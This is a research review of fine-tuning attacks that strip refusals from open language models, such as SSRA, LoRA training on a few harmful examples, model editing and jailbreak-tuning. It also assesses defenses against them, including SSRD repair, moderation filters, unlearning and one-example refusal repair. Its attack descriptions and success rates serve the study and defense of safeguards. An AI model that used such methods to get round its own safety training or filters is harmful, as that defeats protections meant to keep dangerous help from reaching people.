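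The attacker starts with harmful questions, here from SafeBench, and everyday ones. Training moves the model's representations of the harmful questions toward the original model's representations of the everyday ones, which serve as fixed reference points. A second part of the training objective keeps the representations of the everyday questions close to where they began. The model then encodes a harmful question much as it encodes a harmless one, and tends to answer it with knowledge it already had. FigStep's images also seemed to make harmful and harmless questions less distinct in the model's representations, but without any training.

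The standard version of SSRA raised Llama's ASR to as much as 78.7%. A version that measures the distance between representations differently reached 83.3%, with an accuracy of 67.4%, 1.1 points below the original. Without the part of the objective that protects everyday questions, the attack still broke the refusals but reduced Llama's and Beaver's accuracy more. The 83.3% is the best result from 24 combinations of example counts, which the team compared on the same 50 questions it used to report the result, so a fresh set of questions would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

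A filter that looks for harmful answers in training data would miss SSRA, because its data contains none. But the attacker must control the training objective, which fine-tuning services don't allow, so Gong and colleagues list SSRA as impossible against closed models. People with open weights can already train on data that no developer screens, so for them SSRA mainly removes the work of obtaining harmful answers.

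Other fine-tuning attacks have weakened the refusals of commercial models. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that taught a model to be obedient and contained nothing explicitly harmful. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, yet training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. In 2025, Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Refusal Is Not an Option*, weakened GPT-4o's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service by adapting unlearning, a technique for making models forget chosen material.

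### Three more models and the limits of the test

Gong and colleagues repeated the four attacks on a larger Llama 2 and on two newer models. The table gives the success rates, calculated from the baselines and changes reported in the paper.

| Attack | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.0% | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.3% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
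| SSRA | 82.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Model editing | 64.7% | 54.7% | 74.0% |

Fine-tuning remains the strongest attack, and SSRA also works on all three models. Model editing performed quite differently here than in the main experiment. It succeeded on every model and did better than SSRA on Qwen, so the paper's general conclusion that editing has limited effect is too broad. The paper also reports a 39.1-point gain in misalignment score for editing on Qwen, but its formula and published rates give about 19.

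The large effects are convincing because they recur across six models. The smaller differences are less convincing because the paper's reported spreads reflect only variation across three training runs and omit the sampling error from using just 50 questions.

All the models are open and have at most 13 billion weights, so the paper's discussion of closed models is based on simulation. The paper also offers little theory. Gong and colleagues say they relied mainly on experiments because tools for interpreting language models are still limited.

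### Does a safe language model make a safe vision-language model?

The NDSS paper tests only text models, but Gong and colleagues argue that its lessons apply to models that also take images, because these models are built around a language model and their safety depends on its alignment. In FigStep, Gong and colleagues had concluded that the safety of vision-language models "cannot be solely dependent on their underlying LLMs".

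The two statements are compatible if an aligned language model is necessary but not sufficient for a safe vision-language model. If someone removes a language model's refusals, a vision-language model built on it will probably answer harmful typed requests. But FigStep showed that intact refusals may not cover images. Its results even suggest that the choice of language model can matter little for image attacks, since MiniGPT4 resisted these attacks no better with the strictly trained Llama 2 than with the weaker Vicuna models.

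Adding vision can also change the language model itself. When Qi and colleagues joined Llama 2 to an image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA's training data, its rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 0% to 18.8%. The data was harmless, so a developer could weaken the refusals just by teaching the model to discuss pictures. An evaluator should therefore retest typed requests after the vision training, in addition to testing images. Gong and colleagues leave deliberate attacks that fine-tune a model on images for future research.

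### Results on newer models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addressed two weaknesses of the NDSS design. It tried 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack, so a model is less likely to appear robust just because the attack's settings were poorly chosen. Instead of combining harm and utility in one score, it limited the loss of utility and reported the most harmful configuration among those that lowered a general knowledge benchmark score by no more than a tenth.

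When the researchers dropped the utility limit and looked only for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's benchmark accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged may be of little use to an attacker even if it complies with every request.

They tested nine attacks on 21 open models with up to eight billion weights, including five with added defenses. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 within the utility limit. The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. It averaged 0.84, slightly above full fine-tuning at 0.82 and LoRA at 0.81. The small gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA supports Gong's finding that LoRA loses little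 by training so few weights.

In a smaller test, larger models were no more resistant to harmful LoRA training. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8B version. This partly answers the objection that the NDSS paper tested only small models.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods on four models with 1,900 test questions. LoRA needed only 13 examples to substantially weaken the safety training of Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral, but Gemma 2 resisted it. Only ORPO, which trains a model both to imitate harmful answers and to prefer them to refusals, worked well on Gemma 2.

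To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined which words Gemma 2's layers favored as it processed one harmful request. After LoRA training, the later layers still favored apologetic words, while after ORPO they favored words related to the harmful answer. One request is weak evidence for a general mechanism. TamperBench didn't include Gemma models, so it is also unclear whether Gemma 2 would resist LoRA if many settings were tried.

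The study also found a larger drop in utility than Gong's did. LoRA lowered average utility from 74.7 to 68.5 across the four models, whereas in the NDSS paper Llama usually lost only a point or two. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models had become slightly worse at following instructions, which can lower a benchmark score even if the knowledge is intact. The two studies also used different models, benchmarks and training data, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much utility a model loses when LoRA removes its refusals.

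Developers have begun to run such attacks on their own models before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model much larger than any in the NDSS paper. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its performance on general benchmarks.

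The OpenAI team then tested what the model could do without its refusals, which Gong's utility benchmarks don't measure. They trained it further in biology and cybersecurity, with a budget and expertise that few attackers have. Across OpenAI's internal tests, the resulting model was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for this kind of testing, covering the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify an open model. When a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, the dangerous abilities that remain after such an attack matter more than the original model's refusal rate.

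## Choosing and checking a defense against harmful fine-tuning

The choice of defense depends on whether the developer still controls the model when someone fine-tunes it. In the NDSS paper, Gong and colleagues tested three defenses: data filters, "detoxification" of a model before release, and a new repair method, SSRD (Self-Supervised Representation Defense). A company with a fine-tuning service can use all three. The developer of an open model can only filter the text the model first learns from and detoxify the model before release.

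### Filtering the training data

Gong's team tested OpenAI's moderation service, two versions of Llama Guard and a small classifier called GPTFuzz on users' requests, models' answers and the kind of online text that models learn from. The filters typically recognized over 90% of the safe text but missed much of the unsafe text. On unsafe text, the moderation service did well only with online text, GPTFuzz did well only with answers, and both versions of Llama Guard did poorly with all three kinds.

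To test how much damage undetected examples could do, the team collected harmful training examples that both the moderation service and the first Llama Guard had passed. Ten of these raised Llama's ASR by 63 points, compared with 89 for ten unfiltered examples from the same set. On Mistral the filters made no clear difference (27 points against 25). With Yang's milder set, the ten examples that passed both filters raised Llama's ASR by 21 points, while the original ten raised it by only 6. So the harmful examples that pass the filters are not necessarily the least damaging. The experiment doesn't show how often harmful examples pass, which a company would also need to know.

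Filters' second weakness is that they can't stop damage from data that isn't overtly harmful, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes. When Gong's team fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary math problems, Llama's ASR rose by 8 points and Mistral's by 16 or 26, depending on the training method. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues found that training on a database-query task raised GPT-4.1's ASR from 0% to 12.4%, and training on conversation summaries raised Llama 3.1's from 1.5% to 30.9%. Extra safety training beforehand may not help much either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples erased much of the gains from such training.

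A company that cut off every customer whose model became less safe during fine-tuning would punish honest customers too. Gong and colleagues give this as a reason for repairing models afterwards.

### Detoxifying a model before release

Detoxification is meant to remove harmful behavior or knowledge from the model itself. Gong's team tested DINM, which edits the weights to replace harmful content with safe content, and two unlearning methods, WMDP and SOUL. They then attacked the treated models with either LoRA training on ten harmful examples or their own attack, SSRA, which needs no harmful answers. The table gives success rates calculated from the published baselines and changes.

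| Model and treatment | After treatment | After ten harmful examples | After SSRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DINM | 0% | 90.7% | 27.3% |
| Llama, WMDP | 4.0% | 94.7% | 72.7% |
| Llama, SOUL | 4.0% | 84.7% | 12.7% |
| Mistral, DINM | 8.0% | 82.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral, WMDP | 68.0% | 78.7% | 76.7% |
| Mistral, SOUL | 34.0% | 64.0% | 25.3% |

After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 83 to 93 percentage points above its original level, about the same as without any defensive treatment. DINM made Mistral far safer, but the same ten-example attack also reversed that improvement. On three other models, applying DINM before fine-tuning gave results at least as harmful as fine-tuning alone.

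Gong and colleagues single out Mistral after SOUL as an exception because fine-tuning left it no more harmful than the original Mistral, which already answered 64% of the harmful questions. SOUL had lowered that rate to 34%, and fine-tuning erased the whole improvement. SOUL still limited the damage, since the same attack raised untreated Mistral's rate to almost 89%.

DINM and SOUL gave more protection against SSRA, which had reached as high as 83% on untreated Llama. Part of SOUL's apparent success on Llama comes from damage to the model, whose accuracy fell by about 20 points during the attack. Damage explains less of the result on Mistral, where accuracy was only two to four points below the original. This resistance has little practical value for an open model, because an attacker who fails with SSRA can use ordinary fine-tuning.

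Gong and colleagues suggest that unlearning has little to correct because a well-aligned model rarely produces harmful text, and that the unlearning datasets are too narrow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more critical of unlearning in general, reporting that it tends to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods. Even when unlearning succeeds, a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

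### How SSRD works

SSRD moves a model's representations of harmful questions back to where they were before fine-tuning. SSRA uses the same idea in the opposite direction, moving them toward the representations of harmless questions.

The company first runs about 50 harmful instructions through the original model. For each one it records the vector that the final layer produces at the last token, the last piece of the instruction. It then runs the same instructions through the fine-tuned model and compares the two vectors for each. LoRA training reduces the average distance between them:

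$$L_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\left(e_i, e_i^{\text{orig}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of instructions, $e_i$ is the fine-tuned model's representation of instruction $i$, and $e_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's. The distance $d$ is based on the absolute differences between the two vectors' entries. If both models represent a harmful instruction identically, the distance for that instruction is zero.

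The method needs the original model, which a company running a fine-tuning service always has, but it doesn't need written answers. Unlike SSRA, it has no second term to protect ordinary questions. The published code repairs and re-tests Llama in about five minutes on one graphics processor.

### Where SSRD works

Gong's team compared SSRD with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 instructions paired with safe answers. The table shows the results for models fine-tuned with LoRA, as percentage-point changes from the original model's ASR (2% for Llama, 40% for Beaver and 64% for Mistral). A perfect repair would score zero or below.

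| Model and fine-tuning data | Before repair | After training on safe answers | After SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 10 harmful examples | +88.0 | +62.0 | −2.0 |
| Llama, 100 harmful examples | +84.0 | +64.0 | +24.0 |
| Llama, math problems | +8.0 | +60.7 | +2.0 |
| Beaver, 10 harmful examples | +40.0 | +15.3 | −19.3 |
| Beaver, 100 harmful examples | +50.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Beaver, math problems | −2.0 | +17.3 | −2.7 |
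| Mistral, 10 harmful examples | +16.0 | +12.7 | +16.7 |
| Mistral, 100 harmful examples | +28.0 | +14.0 | +19.3 |
| Mistral, math problems | +16.0 | +10.7 | +22.0 |

SSRD worked well on Llama and Beaver, except when Llama had been trained on 100 harmful examples with LoRA. That model still answered about a quarter of the harmful questions after the repair, and its accuracy was 6 points below the original. The number of examples alone doesn't explain this failure, because when all of Llama's weights were retrained on the same 100 examples, SSRD reduced the increase in its rate of harmful answers from 84 points to 4. SSRD also brought Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B to within three points of their original rates.

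Mistral barely improved, and in two cases it ended slightly worse than before the repair. This is partly because SSRD's formula uses only the original model as a guide, so a perfectly repaired model would still answer any harmful question that the original answered. A perfect repair would therefore return Mistral only to 64%.

But SSRD didn't get Mistral back to 64% either. Gong and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's limited original alignment. Perhaps its representations of harmful and harmless instructions never differed much, so restoring them would do little to bring back refusals. The team also used gentler training for the Mistral repairs, which may have contributed. Repair can make a model safer than the original, since two repaired versions of Beaver answered fewer harmful questions than the original Beaver did. Training on the 50 instructions, which the model itself had treated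 as harmful, may have spread refusals to similar questions.

Gong's team used different SSRD settings for different attacks. In practice, a company wouldn't know which attack a customer had tried, if any, so it would have to find one setting that works against every attack or test several on each model.

### Why the comparison method did so badly

In all six of the team's tests, training on safe answers left Llama's attack success rate 59 to 65 points above its original level, whether it had started 8 or 88 points above that level. This training made the versions trained on harmless math far more dangerous. Since the starting point made so little difference, the safe-answer data or the training settings probably determined the result.

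The answers came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe replies to risky questions. A safe answer need not be a refusal, so this training may have taught Llama to engage with questions it used to refuse. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues saw something similar with a related dataset. Gemma 2 had kept refusing after most of their attacks, and "repairing" those versions with ORPO raised the share of unsafe answers by 19 to 40 percentage points. They note that the preferred answers in such datasets are only more benign than the rejected ones, and include much more than refusals.

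On Mistral, however, training on safe answers beat SSRD in all six tests, which the paper's summary doesn't mention when it calls SSRD the most effective repair. Training on safe answers also did more harm to the model's usefulness. Mistral's score on a set of math problems fell to about 19 points below the original model's, whereas SSRD kept the improvement from the math training. SSRD's math result also helps to rule out the simple explanation that it works by making a model refuse everything. The paper's three main utility benchmarks use closed-ended questions and might not have revealed such refusals.

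### Repeated attacks and repairs

After a model is repaired, an attacker can fine-tune it again. Gong's team alternated three rounds of LoRA training on ten harmful examples with three rounds of SSRD. The attacks gradually became less effective, and SSRD kept restoring refusals on Llama and Beaver, mostly without reducing their accuracy. It failed to do so on Mistral.

Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds on Llama 3.1, using ORPO for both attack and repair. As in Gong's test, the attacks became weaker, but the repairs did too, and the model's general performance declined modestly. The two studies used different methods, so SSRD may hold up better, or three rounds may be too few to show a decline. Gong's test also repeated the same attack each round, while a real attacker could change the data.

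### How later repair methods compare

There is little independent evidence on SSRD. The conference's artifact reviewers examined the team's code, which includes one SSRD repair, on Llama fine-tuned with ten harmful examples, and this is among the method's best results. Later comparisons of repair methods, including *The Art of (Mis)alignment* and *Safety at One Shot*, omit SSRD.

The *Safety at One Shot* results are a serious challenge to it, because the method is even simpler. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned damaged models on a single harmful question with a refusal as the answer. The models had first trained on 100 harmful examples:

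| Model | Original ASR | After attack | After one-example repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also took Llama 2, the model on which SSRD had left an ASR of about 26%, from 95.2% to zero. Both studies used the HarmBench classifier as the judge, but their test questions and training data differed, so this isn't a direct contest. The Mistral result is perhaps more telling. An explicit refusal gives the model a target that doesn't depend on how the original behaved, which may be why this method could make Mistral safer than it had been at the start. (It was a newer version of Mistral than Gong's.)

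On Llama 2, a general refusal worked best as the safety example, while a refusal about malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety little and reduced performance on the customer's task. To explain why one example can be enough, the team examined the weight updates that safety examples produce. These updates lie mostly along a few shared directions, nearly opposite to the updates from harmful examples, so training on a single refusal can restore most of the model's safety.

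The study measures performance on customers' tasks and general ability, but not whether the repaired model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Such narrow training could easily make a model refuse too much, so a company should check for this before relying on the defense.

Other methods correct the weights more directly. *LSSF* (2026) also finds that safety depends on a small set of directions that fine-tuning leaves largely unchanged, and uses them to restore refusals. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that its method brought the level of harmful answers back to where it was earlier in nearly all cases, while preserving performance on the new task. In its tests, fine-tuning on refusals helped less, which conflicts with the one-example result. The conflict may be due to which refusals each team used and how long it trained on them. Testing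 all these methods on the same damaged models would help settle it.

### Defenses that have to survive release

Developers of defenses for open-weight models often report that their defenses withstand thousands of steps of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier review, report that outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best.

Results from their own benchmark, TamperBench, support this skepticism. They applied seven such defenses to three models with eight billion weights, and none resisted the full set of attacks while preserving utility. Four of the defenses changed the average harm score by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Two others cut Llama's score on a general knowledge benchmark from around 0.4 to below 0.1 and still left it easy to misalign. TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training, lowered the average harm score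 on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

The defenses did better against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defense called Booster reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A fine-tuning service can create similar conditions by screening data and limiting training, so Booster could be useful there, along with filtering the data and repairing the model afterward. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines Booster with Vaccine, another defense of this kind, particularly for use by fine-tuning services.

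A different approach for open models is to keep dangerous knowledge out of their training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion weights, so that removing their refusals would expose less. Gong's filter tests are only slightly relevant to this approach. The moderation service recognized unsafe online text well, but that text came from collections of hateful and toxic comments, which are much easier to spot than a technical passage useful to both doctors and attackers.

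Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model also has limits, because a model with web access can look it up. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods stopped models from passing on harmful material they had retrieved, but that this protection didn't survive tampering. It lists making such a safeguard withstand tampering as an unsolved problem.
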